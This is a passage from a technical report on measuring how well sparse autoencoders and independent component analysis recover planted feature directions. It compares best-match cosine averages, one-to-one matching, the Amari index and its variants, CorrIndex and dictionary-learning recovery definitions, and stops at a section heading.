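The gap can be much larger. Suppose 99 of 100 planted features lie in a very tight cluster. One latent is at the cluster's centre, and the other 99 are on the remaining feature. Both best-match averages are then close to 1, while the one-to-one score is about 0.02. So high best-match averages don't guarantee any particular one-to-one score, unless both averages are exactly 1.

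It is debatable whether 0.666 is a fair score for the last row. The two features have a cosine of 0.99, so the latent halfway between them is only 4° from each. The best-match average is the better measure of whether the autoencoder has a latent close to every planted direction, but 0.666 better reflects how many separate features it has found, which is two out of three.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso calculate feature uniqueness by finding the most similar planted feature for each latent, counting the distinct features in that list, and dividing by the number of latents. This takes less computation because it needs no one-to-one matching. Feature uniqueness is 0.75 for the duplicate dictionary and 0.67 for the crowded pair. But it ignores how similar the matches are, so two latents turned by 44° have a uniqueness of 1 even though the autoencoder has found neither feature. It can therefore supplement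 the average over latents but not replace it.

### When the scores must agree

The crowded pair depends on two planted features being close together. If the features are far enough apart compared with the learner's errors, requiring a one-to-one matching can't change the score.

Suppose every planted feature has a latent within a distance e, and any two planted features are more than 2e apart. Then no two features can have the same nearest latent, because both would be within e of it and so, by the triangle inequality, at most 2e apart. Pairing each feature with its nearest latent is therefore one-to-one. This pairing gives every feature its best match, so no other pairing can have a higher total. The one-to-one score divided by the number of planted features then equals the average best-match score over planted features.

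If there are also no spare latents, the average over latents is the same too, so all three scores are equal. Each latent is within e of its partner, and every other feature is more than 2e from that partner, so every other feature is more than e from the latent. The partner is therefore also the latent's nearest feature.

The argument is easier to apply in terms of cosines. If a latent has a cosine of at least c with two features, the angle between those features is at most twice the angle whose cosine is c. Their own cosine is therefore at least

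2c² − 1.

*A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity* (2021) derives the general version, where the two cosines can differ, and shows that it is tighter than the bound from straight-line distance. For c = 0.9, angles give a bound of 0.62 and straight-line distances give 0.60.

The bound also works for absolute cosines. If a latent points away from a feature, we can flip the feature's sign without changing any absolute cosine, then apply the bound. *Metric distances derived from cosine similarity and Pearson and Spearman correlations* (2012) uses the same trick to prove triangle inequalities that ignore sign.

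A single latent can reach a cosine of 0.9 with two features only if the features have a cosine of at least 0.62 with each other. The minimum is 0.81 for a cosine of 0.95 and 0.28 for 0.8. For 0.7 it is slightly below zero, so one latent can reach 0.7 with two perpendicular features, as the merger does. A latent can have a cosine of c or more with at most 1/c² mutually perpendicular features, because the squares of its cosines with them can't add up to more than 1. At a cosine of 0.5, one latent could be the match for four such features.

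*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* counts a latent as shared between two autoencoders only if its cosine with its partner is at least 0.7. At that threshold, nearest-neighbour matching could count one latent twice, although the paper found almost the same fraction of shared latents with one-to-one matching. A threshold of 0.9 would rule out double counting for any two directions whose cosine with each other is below 0.62.

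The two scores can also be close when recovery is imperfect. Suppose no two planted features have a cosine of 0.62 or more, and 90% of them have a latent with a cosine of at least 0.9. These latents are all different, so a one-to-one pairing can match each of these features to its best latent. In that pairing, only the other 10% of features can score below their best cosines, which are under 0.9. The one-to-one score is therefore less than 0.09 below the average best cosine over planted features.

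Crowded pairs are rare in synthetic data with random directions. The benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso starts from random directions and then pushes them further apart. A planted feature there has an average absolute cosine of only about 0.15 with its most similar neighbour. If two features have that cosine, no latent can have a cosine above 0.76 with both. Some pairs are closer, but a benchmark like this will seldom produce the one situation where matching is indispensable. To test for it, an experimenter has to plant clusters of similar features on purpose.

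The same benchmark recommends 4,096 latents for its 16,384 features, so most features can't have a latent of their own. We can instead swap the roles of features and latents. If every latent is within e of some planted feature, and the latents are more than 2e apart, no two latents share a nearest feature. The average over latents then equals the one-to-one score divided by the smaller width. The experimenter can't arrange these conditions in advance, because training determines where the latents go, but can easily check them afterward.

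### Duplicated latents

The errors in the table resemble faults that researchers have found in real autoencoders. The simplest is duplication, where several latents represent the same thing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, lists three possible causes: too little pressure towards sparsity, imbalanced training data, and training that settles on a poor solution with repeated features.

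Some designs make duplication hard to avoid. In *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024) split one large autoencoder into many small ones, called experts, and send each data point to only one of them. This reduces computation, but a feature that occurs in data sent to several experts needs a latent in each. On GPT-2 small activations, they found that about 0% of decoder directions in ordinary TopK autoencoders had a neighbour with a cosine above 0.9, compared with 5% to 10% in autoencoders with experts. In *Beyond Redundancy*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) report 99% less redundancy than in earlier designs of this kind after sending each data point to several experts and changing how the encoder weights scale.

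The effect of extra copies on the scores depends on whether there are more latents than planted features. If the numbers are equal, each extra copy takes the place of a feature, as in the duplicate dictionary. This lowers the average over planted features and the one-to-one score, but not the average over latents. If an autoencoder instead has five latents for four features and uses the fifth as a copy, both best-match averages are 1. The one-to-one score is also 1, unless we divide by the number of latents, which gives 0.8. Searching for similar decoder columns, as Mudide and colleagues do, finds such copies without any planted features.

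With absolute cosines, two nearly opposite latents, like the pairs that Sun and colleagues studied, also look like two copies of one feature. The average over latents then counts both as correct. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that the less active latent in such a pair always seemed uninterpretable, and conjectures that it cancels out mistaken activations of the other.

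### Feature splitting

When researchers train wider autoencoders on the same data, several specific latents often replace one general latent, which is called feature splitting. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues studied a small language model with autoencoders of increasing width. The autoencoder with 512 latents had one that fired on base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. The one with 4,096 latents had three: one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits, and one for strings that encode readable text. The one with 16,384 had many more. Similar latents had similar decoder directions.

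Bricken and colleagues conjecture that the true features come in tight clusters, and that a small dictionary covers each cluster with a few less specific latents. If so, crowded pairs should be common in language models, though they are rare in random synthetic data. A narrow autoencoder could then have a high best-match average while missing most of the individual features.

Another possible reading is that the specific latents are mixtures of simpler features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compares small autoencoders with larger ones and finds that some latents of a large autoencoder have a high cosine with several latents of the small one, which suggests that they combine or interpolate between the small one's latents. The paper uses a cosine threshold to separate new latents from those that mostly repeat old ones, and latents below about 0.7 tended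 to improve the reconstruction. An equal mixture of two perpendicular latents has a cosine of 0.707 with each, so it would fall just above 0.7 and count as a repeat. The paper links every pair above the threshold instead of matching latents one-to-one, which is sensible here because a mixture has no single correct partner.

With planted features, the one-to-one score depends on the level of detail at which the experimenter planted them. If the experimenter planted one general feature and the autoencoder split it into three latents close to it, one-to-one matching counts two of the latents as surplus. If the experimenter planted the three specific features and the autoencoder found only the general one, matching counts two features as missing. The best-match averages can stay high in both cases.

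Suvorikova and colleagues avoid this all-or-nothing choice by using a method in which a latent can be divided among several counterparts. They weight each latent in proportion to its energy, the average square of its code, and look for the way to move the weights of one dictionary onto the other over the least total distance. If a latent splits into four parts, each active on a separate quarter of its energy, each part has an activation similarity of only √(1/4) = 0.5 with the original. One-to-one matching would pair the original with one part and leave out the other three, while their method assigns a quarter of the original to each of the four.

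The choice of weights can determine whether the crowded pair scores well or badly. Suppose the three planted features are active equally often, never together and always with a code of 1, and only one of the two latents on a₃ is active at a time. The halfway latent then has almost two-thirds of the total energy, which is close to the combined share of a₁ and a₂. With energy weights, the best way of moving the weights gives an average cosine of about 0.97. With equal weights for all latents, the same calculation gives 0.658, the one-to-one score. (Both figures leave out the smoothing term that Suvorikova and colleagues add to make the solution unique.) An autoencoder that uses one latent for two similar features scores badly with equal weights, which count latents, but well with energy weights, which measure how much of the activity has a good counterpart.

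Splitting can also happen because a feature isn't a single direction. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) considers features that fill a plane or a larger space. It proves that splitting is unavoidable if the reconstruction must be accurate and fewer latents can be active at once than the feature has dimensions. For a plane with one active latent at a time and no negative codes, seven latents are needed for every point to have a cosine of at least 0.9 with one of them. If two latents can be active and codes may be negative, two perpendicular axes are enough to describe the plane, but any other perpendicular pair does so equally well. The rotation in the table then isn't an error, and a score of 0.707 only reflects which axes the experimenter chose.

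### Mixing of correlated features

The merger has a milder and probably more common form. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show that an autoencoder with too few latents mixes correlated features, because representing two features imperfectly can leave less error than representing one perfectly. Their simplest test used one latent for two perpendicular features. When the features were independent, the latent learned the first one correctly. When the second feature could fire only with the first, the latent learned a mix of both, and its cosine with the second was about a quarter of its cosine with the first.

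If the latent lies in the plane of the two features, these cosines are 0.970 and 0.243. Here is how that compares with a latent that has learned only the first feature:

| Latent | Averaged over planted features | Averaged over latents | One-to-one, divided by planted features |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feature only | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Mixture | 0.606 | 0.970 | 0.485 |

The average over planted features is higher for the mixture, even though the latent is less accurate. This is a good reason not to use that average alone when an autoencoder is narrower than the planted dictionary. The one-to-one score correctly falls, but only by 0.015. The average over latents falls by more and takes less compute than matching.

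Mixing also occurs in autoencoders trained on language models. Chanin and colleagues added 64 new latents to trained autoencoders for Gemma-2-2b and kept training them. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, its decoder direction should move along the new latent's direction. The old decoder directions moved more along the new ones than along random directions at every width from 128 to 65,536, and far more at widths of 4,096 and below.

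### Absorption

Widening the autoencoder reduces mixing but makes another fault, absorption, more likely, and none of the three scores measures it well. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe a latent that fires on words starting with S but not on "short". A separate latent for "short" fires instead, and its direction includes some of the "starts with S" direction. The specific latent has absorbed the general feature, so one active latent represents both. Chanin and colleagues prove that this lowers the sparsity penalty without adding any reconstruction error.

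They reproduced the effect with four perpendicular planted features and four latents. The general feature f₀ was present in 25% of data points, and the specific feature f₁ was present in 5%, always alongside f₀. The decoder learned f₀, f₂ and f₃ correctly, but the latent for f₁ pointed along f₀ + f₁. That latent has a cosine similarity of 0.707 with f₁, and the other three latents match their features perfectly, so all three scores are (1 + 0.707 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.927.

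The score does show that something is wrong with the latent for f₁. But the latent for f₀ gets a perfect 1, even though it doesn't fire when f₁ is present, which is a fifth of the time that it should fire. Matching can't reveal this because the fault is in the encoder and the scores use only the decoder.

In a language model, even the part of the fault that appears in the decoder may be too small to notice. The latent for "short" had a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, but it fired about five times as strongly, which offset the small cosine. If the rest of the latent's direction exactly matched the true "short" feature, and that feature were at right angles to "starts with S", the latent's cosine with the feature would still be 0.993.

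Scoring the encoder directions instead doesn't solve the problem. In the solution that Chanin and colleagues analyse in their proof, the encoder direction is f₀ − f₁ for the general feature and f₁ for the specific one. The encoder scores are therefore also 0.927, but now the latent for f₀ has the cosine of 0.707 and the latent for f₁ has the perfect match. A researcher can see this disagreement only by comparing the encoder and decoder cosines pair by pair. This comparison can also help distinguish absorption from the mixing of correlated features, which changes the encoder and decoder in roughly the same way.

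## The Amari index and other indices from independent component analysis

The one-to-one score can't distinguish a rotation of two planted features from unrelated noise, because it doesn't use most of the cosine table. Independent component analysis has older scores that use every cell of a different table, the gain matrix, and most of these scores need no matching.

### Blind source separation and the gain matrix

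The earlier example of two voices and two microphones is a case of blind source separation, called blind because the weights with which each microphone picks up the voices are unknown. The recordings are x = As, where s holds the original signals, called sources, and A is the mixing matrix, whose columns correspond to the planted features. Independent component analysis looks for a matrix W that makes the outputs y = Wx statistically independent. Amari, Cichocki and Yang explain in *A New Learning Algorithm for Blind Signal Separation* (1996) that this can recover the sources only up to their order and scale.

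In a simulation the experimenter knows A and can check the result. Write Â for the estimated mixing matrix, which is the inverse of W. The gain matrix is

S = A⁻¹Â.

Since Â = AS, each column of S is a recipe for one learned direction in terms of the true ones. Take

| S | Learned direction 1 | Learned direction 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True direction 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| True direction 2 | 0.2 | 1 |

Here the first learned direction is a₁ + 0.2a₂, and the second is 0.1a₁ + a₂.

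If recovery is perfect, Â equals APD, where P reorders the columns and D rescales them. Then S = A⁻¹APD = PD, which has exactly one nonzero entry in each row and column. Conversely, if S has this form, then Â = AS is a reordered and rescaled copy of A. For the swapped and rescaled dictionary in the report's first example, S has rows (0, 0.5) and (2, 0). Scoring a dictionary then means measuring how far S is from a scaled permutation matrix.

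### The Amari index, term by term

Amari and colleagues needed such a measure to follow their algorithm as it learned. In their example, a random matrix mixed a noise source with two regular signals, and the algorithm extracted the regular signals after about half a second. Their index is

E = the sum over all rows of [(sum of the row's absolute entries) / (its largest absolute entry) − 1] + the same sum over all columns.

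For the gain matrix above, the four terms are:

| | Absolute sum | Largest entry | Sum / largest − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Row 2 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Column 1 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Column 2 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The index is 0.6.

Dividing the absolute values in a row by the largest one gives one value of 1 and N − 1 values between 0 and 1. The row's term is the sum of these values minus 1, so it lies between 0 and N − 1. Each column's term has the same range, so the index, which adds the terms for all N rows and N columns, lies between 0 and 2N(N − 1). If S is invertible, the index is 0 only when S is a scaled permutation matrix. The index reaches its maximum when all entries have the same absolute value. For two perpendicular features with both latents turned by 45°, every entry is 0.707 or −0.707, so the index is 4, the maximum for N = 2.

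In the Amari index, a column term is large when one learned direction mixes several true ones, and a row term is large when one true direction appears in several learned ones. With only the column terms, an estimate that contained the same true direction twice could get a perfect score.

However, the index breaks down when a dictionary misses a feature. In the duplicate dictionary from the previous section, with four perpendicular features, no latent contains any of the missed feature, so its row in S is all zeros and its term is 0/0. In real dictionaries, noise makes the row nonzero, but the index then depends on that noise. If one entry in the row is 0.01, the index is 1.01. If all four are 0.01, it is 4.04. The one-to-one score is about 0.75 in both cases. This problem rarely matters in independent component analysis, where the estimated matrix is normally invertible and so has no all-zero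 rows, but sparse autoencoders often miss features.

The index can also miss errors when the space has more dimensions than there are true directions. A is then not square, and Sobhani and colleagues replace its inverse with the pseudoinverse A†. This gives the combination of true directions closest to each learned direction and discards the part outside their span. Suppose there are two perpendicular features, and each of two latents mixes a different one with an equal amount of noise perpendicular to both. S then has 0.707 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the index is 0. Unlike the one-to-one score, the index distinguishes this dictionary from the rotation, but it does so by giving the noisy dictionary a perfect score. Sobhani and colleagues write that the index is zero only for perfect recovery, but this holds only when A is square and invertible.

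Many papers compute the index from WA, which is the inverse of S. The two matrices have the same index when N = 2, but their indices can differ for larger N. For example, a 3-by-3 matrix with ones on the diagonal, 0.5 directly above the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has an index of 2.0, while its inverse has an index of 2.5.

### Five ways to write the same value

Papers also divide the index by different numbers. In their noisy test with 100 directions, Sobhani and colleagues report an Amari index of about 3,200. Here is how that value would look under the common conventions:

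| Divide by | Range for N directions | The value 3,200, with N = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 to 2N(N − 1) | 3,200 |
| N | 0 to 2(N − 1) | 32 |
| 2N | 0 to N − 1 | 16 |
| N(N − 1) | 0 to 2 | 0.32 |
| 2N(N − 1) | 0 to 1 | 0.16 |

Amari and colleagues don't divide the sum by anything. Neither does *L1-Regularized ICA* (2024), which counts a run as a success if the sum is below a threshold. The sum's range grows roughly with the square of N, so a threshold that suits ten sources would be far too strict for a hundred. *Undercomplete Blind Subspace Deconvolution via Linear Prediction* (2007) divides the sum by its full range.

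*Linear Independent Component Analysis via Optimal Transport* (2026) divides the Amari sum by 2N and plots the result against the number of sources, N. With 10,000 samples, both its own method and FastICA, a standard algorithm, get sharply worse at around 40 sources. Under this normalization, the index grows with N even when the relative size of the errors stays the same. If every off-diagonal entry is 1% of the diagonal ones, the index is 0.01 × (N − 1), which is 0.09 for 10 sources and 0.39 for 40. This steady growth can't explain a sudden jump, but it makes results for small and large N harder to compare.

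Even the version that runs from 0 to 1 is hard to interpret, because random guessing doesn't score close to 1. The index is roughly 0.3 for a 100-by-100 matrix of independent Gaussian numbers, because the largest absolute value in each row is several times the average. The 0.16 in the table is therefore about halfway between perfect recovery and chance.

### Does the scale of the columns matter?

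The manuals of two R packages differ on whether the Amari index is scale invariant. Nordhausen, in *Amari Error*, writes that it is not and that users should scale matrices the same way before comparing algorithms. Helwig, in *Independent Component Analysis*, writes that it is invariant to rescaling the columns of either matrix.

Lengthening a learned direction without turning it can change the index. Multiplying the first column of the earlier S by 10 does this to the first learned direction, and the rows become (10, 0.1) and (2, 1). The column terms are still 0.2 and 0.1, because scaling a column multiplies its sum and its largest entry by the same factor. But the row terms change from 0.1 and 0.2 to 0.01 and 0.5, so the index rises from 0.6 to 0.81.

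Nordhausen is right that rescaling can change the index, although an index of 0 stays 0. Helwig's manual illustrates the claim that rescaling doesn't change the index by comparing a random matrix with a reordered and rescaled copy of itself, for which the index is 0 whatever the scale. Helwig's function, published in *R/acy.R*, doesn't normalise the columns first.

Rescaling can also make a dictionary look better without changing its learned directions. Multiplying the first column by 5 raises the index to 1.32, but multiplying it by 100 lowers it to 0.35.

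The original paper's example shows that this can happen by accident. Its three sources have amplitudes of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, so if the outputs all have the same strength, the largest entries of WA are about 1, 10 and 100. If the loudest source then leaks into the quietest source's output at a tenth of the wanted signal's strength, the leak adds 0.101 to the index. The same relative leak in the other direction adds 0.2.

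Fixing the scale before computing S solves this problem. For dictionaries, the natural choice is to give every column of A and Â length 1. If the true directions are perpendicular, the index in the example is then 0.599, whether or not a column has been multiplied by 10. Nordhausen's function has an option, off by default, to give the rows of W and A⁻¹ length 1 instead. *On asymptotics of ICA estimators and their performance indices* (Ilmonen, Nordhausen and colleagues, 2012) describes a third convention, common in signal processing, which gives every source and every output a variance of 1. These conventions generally lead to different values, so a paper should state which one it uses.

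Bad scaling can make the index close to 0 even when separation fails completely. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Calculating Crosstalk Error for Blind Source Separation* gives an example with five outputs that all carry the same source. One entry of the gain matrix is 100,000 and the others are at most 10, so dividing by the largest entry makes almost all the others negligible. The index, divided by N(N − 1), is 0.00002. Scaling each output so that its largest entry is 1 raises the index to 0.20, still only a tenth of the maximum of 2. The four lost sources add little to the index because each of their columns has only one nonzero entry, which is tiny, and therefore a term of 0. The paper's correction adds a penalty whenever two outputs have their largest entry in the same column, which raises the score to 1.30.

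### Relatives of the index

The next table compares the Amari index with four other indices. Every row has two perpendicular true directions. CorrIndex always uses columns of length 1, while the others use the gain matrix unchanged.

| Learned dictionary | Amari | Comon | Moreau and Macchi | Minimum distance | CorrIndex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight mixing, as in the example | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.012 |
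| The same, with the first learned column multiplied by 10 | 0.81 | 414 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.012 |
| Rotation by 45° | 4 | 0.69 | 4 | 1 | 0.29 |
| Each direction mixed with its own noise | 0 | 2.34 | 0 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Range | 0 to 4 | No upper limit | 0 to 4 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

Pierre Comon published his index in 1994, before the Amari index. For each row and each column, it adds the squared difference between the sum of absolute values and 1, and the absolute difference between the sum of squares and 1. It is 0 only if each row and column contains a single 1 or −1 and zeros elsewhere. Because it doesn't divide by the largest entry, it increases when the noisy directions contain too little of the true ones. But it has no upper limit. Even with columns of length 1, the entries of S can become very large if the true directions are nearly parallel, because A⁻¹ then has large entries. In the noisy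 test with 100 directions, Comon's index was about 18,000, which is hard to interpret on its own.

Eric Moreau and Odile Macchi's index, also from 1994, is the Amari formula with squared entries. Squaring makes small unwanted entries count for less. If a row has a largest entry of 1 and 99 others of 0.1, its Amari term is 9.9, but its squared term is 0.99. The squared version is natural for signals because the square of an amplitude is its power, so each term compares unwanted power with wanted power. It has the same range and sensitivity to scale as the Amari index.

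The similarity has led to confusion over names. *Stochastic algorithms with descent guarantees for ICA* (2018) calls the squared formula the "Amari distance", although it cites Moreau and Macchi. In *Identifying Dependent Components from Multi-domain Linear Mixtures* (2026), Xu, Parkkonen and colleagues warn that several recent implementations use squares and that their results can't be compared with those from the standard version. In the first row of the table, the choice of formula changes the score by a factor of six. Xu and colleagues report the Amari distance only as a secondary measure, after a version of the MCC that they compute separately for each data set because the signs of the recovered signals can differ between data sets.

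Another variant handles grouped sources, such as the axes of a feature that fills a plane, where the score shouldn't depend on which axes the learner found. *Undercomplete Blind Subspace Deconvolution via Linear Prediction* divides the gain matrix into blocks, sums the absolute entries in each block, and applies the Amari formula to the table of sums. If four perpendicular features form two planes and the latents in each plane are turned by 45°, the ordinary index is 8 out of a maximum of 24. The block version is 0, because each learned plane contains only one true plane. *Towards Nonstationary, Nonparametric Independent Process Analysis with Unknown Source Component Dimensions* (2010) extends the idea to groups of different sizes. For autoencoders, the experimenter would also need to know which latents belong together.

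### The minimum distance index

Ilmonen and colleagues wanted an index that doesn't depend on how an algorithm scales its outputs. They start from G = WA, whose rows belong to the outputs, and look for the reordering and rescaling of those rows that brings G closest to the identity matrix I:

D = (1/√(N − 1)) × the smallest possible ‖CG − I‖,

where C can be any scaled permutation matrix and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries.

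The search first rescales the rows of G and then matches them to sources. If row g represents source j, the best rescaling leaves a squared distance of 1 − gⱼ²/‖g‖². The second step matches each source to a different row so that the total of gⱼ²/‖g‖² is as large as possible. This is the assignment problem again, and Ilmonen and colleagues solve it with the Hungarian method. In the example, the rows of G are proportional to (1, −0.1) and (−0.2, 1). The best total is 0.990 + 0.962 = 1.952, so D is the square root of 2 − 1.952, or 0.22.

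Since gⱼ²/‖g‖² is the squared cosine between a row and the axis of source j, the minimum distance index is a one-to-one score. Unlike the MCC, it uses squared cosines and measures them in the coordinates of the sources instead of the original space. For the five outputs that all carry the same source, only one row can be matched to that source, so D is 1, the worst possible value.

Ilmonen and colleagues state that D is 1 only if all rows of G point in the same direction. This is not quite right, because the index ignores the signs of the entries. D is also 1 for the 45° rotation, whose rows are perpendicular because they are proportional to (1, 1) and (1, −1).

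The index depends on the scale of the true directions. In the example, multiplying the first column of A by 10 raises D from 0.22 to 0.89. This is harmless when all planted features have length 1. Ilmonen and colleagues show that allowing rescaling on both sides fails, because a dictionary with real mixing would get a perfect score. For instance, if G has rows (1, 0) and (0.5, 1), suitable scales can make the 0.5 as small as we like while keeping both ones.

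*Robustifying Independent Component Analysis by Adjusting for Group-Wise Stationary Noise* (2018) chooses this index over Amari's for its theoretical properties, including that statisticians can predict its value for large samples. Ilmonen and colleagues tested this with three sources. In theory, n(N − 1)D², where n is the sample size, should average 77.9 for the FOBI algorithm and 31.8 for the best version of FastICA they tried. With 10,000 samples, D would typically be about 0.06 for FOBI and 0.04 for FastICA. An experimenter can therefore tell whether a poor score comes from a bug or too little data, but nobody has a comparable prediction for sparse autoencoders.

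### CorrIndex

Sobhani and colleagues go back to the table of absolute cosines, which needs no inverse. With N planted features and N latents, their index is

CorrIndex = (1/2N) × [the sum over planted features of (1 − best cosine) + the sum over latents of (1 − best cosine)].

It is the average amount by which the best matches fall short of 1, taken in both directions. For the three-by-three table used earlier to explain matching, it is 0.19. In the noisy test with 100 directions, it took 0.4 milliseconds, compared with 2.9 for the Amari index. It was more than ten times faster than Hungarian matching.

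The proof that a value of 0 means perfect recovery is short:

1. No cosine exceeds 1, so no term in the sums can be negative. If the index is 0, every term must be 0, and every feature and every latent has a best cosine of exactly 1.
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, two vectors of length 1 have an absolute cosine of 1 only if they are equal or opposite. So every planted feature has an identical latent, up to sign, and vice versa.
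3. If the planted features are all different, one latent can't be identical to two of them. The N features therefore need N different latents, and there are only N. The learned dictionary is a reordering of the planted one, with some signs flipped.

Sobhani and colleagues leave out the condition in the last step, but the proof fails without it. If the true columns are u, u and v and the learned ones are u, v and v, every best cosine is 1 and the index is 0, yet no reordering turns one dictionary into the other. Planted features are normally all different, so the omission has no practical consequences.

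A value near 0 guarantees much less. In the crowded pair, one latent represents two similar features, yet CorrIndex is only 0.013.

How small must CorrIndex be to rule this out? Let μ be the coherence of the planted dictionary, the largest absolute cosine between two of its features. If one latent is the best match for two features, its cosines with them add up to at most 2√((1 + μ)/2), which it reaches by lying halfway between them. The two features together then fall short of 2 by at least 2 − 2√((1 + μ)/2). But the total shortfall over all features is at most 2N times CorrIndex. So if

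CorrIndex < (1 − √((1 + μ)/2)) / N,

no two features share a best match. The best matches then form a one-to-one pairing, and the one-to-one score is at least 1 − 2 × CorrIndex.

For the crowded pair, with N = 3 and μ = 0.9, the limit is 0.0084, and the actual value of 0.013 is above it. For 1,000 features with a coherence of 0.3, the limit is about 0.0002. Few trained autoencoders will have a CorrIndex that low, so in practice computing the CorrIndex can't replace matching.

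Avoiding the inverse also changes which errors count as large. Suppose two true directions have a cosine of 0.99, and the latent for the first is turned by 2° towards the second. Its cosine with the first direction is still 0.999, but its column in the gain matrix is (0.75, 0.25), so in the Amari index the wrong direction has a third of the weight of the right one. The crowded pair has an Amari index of 2 out of 12 however similar its two features are, while CorrIndex approaches 0 as they become more similar.

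The 2° error matters when separating voices, because W would let a good deal of the wrong voice through. The cosine is more relevant for checking whether a decoder direction is close to a planted one.

### Overcomplete dictionaries

The Amari index has a more basic problem with most sparse autoencoders. If a learner exactly recovers three directions in a plane at 120° to each other, then Â = A, and we would like S to be the identity matrix. But A has two rows and three columns, so it has no inverse, and we again have to use the pseudoinverse.

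For these directions, AAᵀ is 1.5 times the identity matrix, so A† = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹ = (2/3)Aᵀ. The gain matrix is therefore two-thirds of the table of cosines. The cosines are 1 on the diagonal and −1/2 elsewhere, which gives

| S | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted feature 1 | 2/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Planted feature 2 | −1/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 |
| Planted feature 3 | −1/3 | −1/3 | 2/3 |

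Each row and column has an absolute sum of 4/3 and a largest entry of 2/3, so each contributes 2 − 1 = 1 to the Amari index. The index is therefore 6, half its worst possible value of 12, even though the dictionary is perfect. The minimum distance index is 0.71. CorrIndex and the one-to-one error are both 0 because every feature has a latent with a cosine of 1.

The problem is worse if we rotate the learned dictionary. The three entries in any row or column of S add up to 0, so the largest absolute value equals the sum of the other two, and every term is 1. The Amari index is therefore 6 at every angle, so the perfect dictionary scores the same as one rotated by 30°, whose latents are as far from the planted features as a rotation can put them.

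This happens because three directions in a plane are linearly dependent. The first is minus the sum of the other two, so a learned direction can be written as many different combinations of the three. The pseudoinverse gives the combination with the smallest sum of squared weights, which spreads the direction over all three features. More generally, with N directions in M dimensions, A†A has rank at most M, so if N is larger than M, it cannot be the identity matrix or any other scaled permutation matrix.

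In high dimensions the effect is smaller but doesn't disappear. The early autoencoder experiments at Conjecture used 512 random directions in 256 dimensions. For a perfect copy of such a dictionary, the diagonal entries of S are about 256/512 = 0.5. S is a projection matrix, so the squares in each row add up to that row's diagonal entry. The squares of the other 511 entries therefore add up to about 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, which gives those entries a typical size of 0.022. Assuming they are roughly Gaussian, the index is about 0.035 on the scale from 0 to 1, while an unrelated random dictionary scores about 0.25. The index would still separate good dictionaries from bad ones here, but its best value depends on the planted dictionary, so a reader couldn't tell how much of a score came from the learner's errors.

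Replacing the gain matrix with cosines in the Amari formula wouldn't help. Any two planted features that aren't perpendicular have a nonzero cosine, which would count as an error even after perfect recovery. CorrIndex avoids this by using only the best matches.

Nobody seems to have published an evaluation of a sparse autoencoder that uses the Amari index. The closest example is from classical sparse coding. *A Truncated EM Approach for Spike-and-Slab Sparse Coding* (2012) uses the index to compare learned directions with the ones that generated the data, averaging over 15 runs. With 128,000 or more data points, the best values were below 0.006. They were higher when the data didn't come from the distribution the method assumed.

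The index could work for an autoencoder in the same way if there were as many latents as planted features and no more features than dimensions. But researchers mostly use sparse autoencoders because they expect more features than dimensions, so a score for these overcomplete dictionaries has to compare columns directly, without inverting the matrix. Theory for these models also describes recovery up to a permutation. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions on the dictionary and the codes, a low reconstruction error makes the sparse codes nearly unique except for their order.

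## Dictionary distances in sparse coding and compressed sensing

Researchers in sparse coding and compressed sensing have worked with overcomplete dictionaries for decades. In compressed sensing, researchers recover sparse codes from a small number of measurements when they already know the dictionary. Both fields compare columns directly, without inverting a matrix. Each of their theorems on when a learner can find the planted dictionary needs a definition of what counts as finding it.

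### What recovery means in a theorem

The strictest definition is an exact match up to order and scale. Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, use it for noiseless data and dictionaries with as many directions as dimensions, n. They assume that each direction is active randomly and independently. About n log n data points are then enough to make the factorization unique, up to order and scale, among those in which no direction is active more often than the most frequently active direction in the true dictionary. If each point uses only about one direction, fewer points can't be enough, because some directions would probably never appear in the data.

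That result doesn't give a way to find the factorization. Spielman and colleagues note that earlier theorems had shown the planted dictionary is probably a local minimum of the training objective, which leaves open whether an algorithm ever reaches it. Their own algorithm provably finds the dictionary when there are about n² log² n points and at most about √n active directions per point. They conjecture that about n log n points would be enough.

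With noise, an exact match is too much to ask. Arora, Ge and Moitra (2013), in *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries*, call two dictionaries column-wise ε-close if some reordering and some choice of signs bring every column within ε of its partner. The smallest such ε is the worst-direction error:

the smallest value, over all signed permutations, of [the largest ‖aᵢ − sᵢb_σ(i)‖ over all i],

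where σ is the reordering and each sᵢ is 1 or −1. Adding up the squared distances instead of taking the largest distance gives the signed-permutation error:

the smallest value, over all signed permutations, of [the sum of ‖aᵢ − sᵢb_σ(i)‖² over all i].

For N directions of length 1, this equals 2N × (1 − MCC), so it is the one-to-one score in other units.

Arora and colleagues prove that their algorithm reaches any chosen ε if the planted dictionary has low coherence and the codes are sparse enough. The number of data points it needs grows with the logarithm of 1/ε without noise, and roughly with 1/ε² with Gaussian noise. The theorem also assumes that each feature's nonzero codes average to zero, which excludes planted data with non-negative codes.

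### When the average and the worst direction disagree

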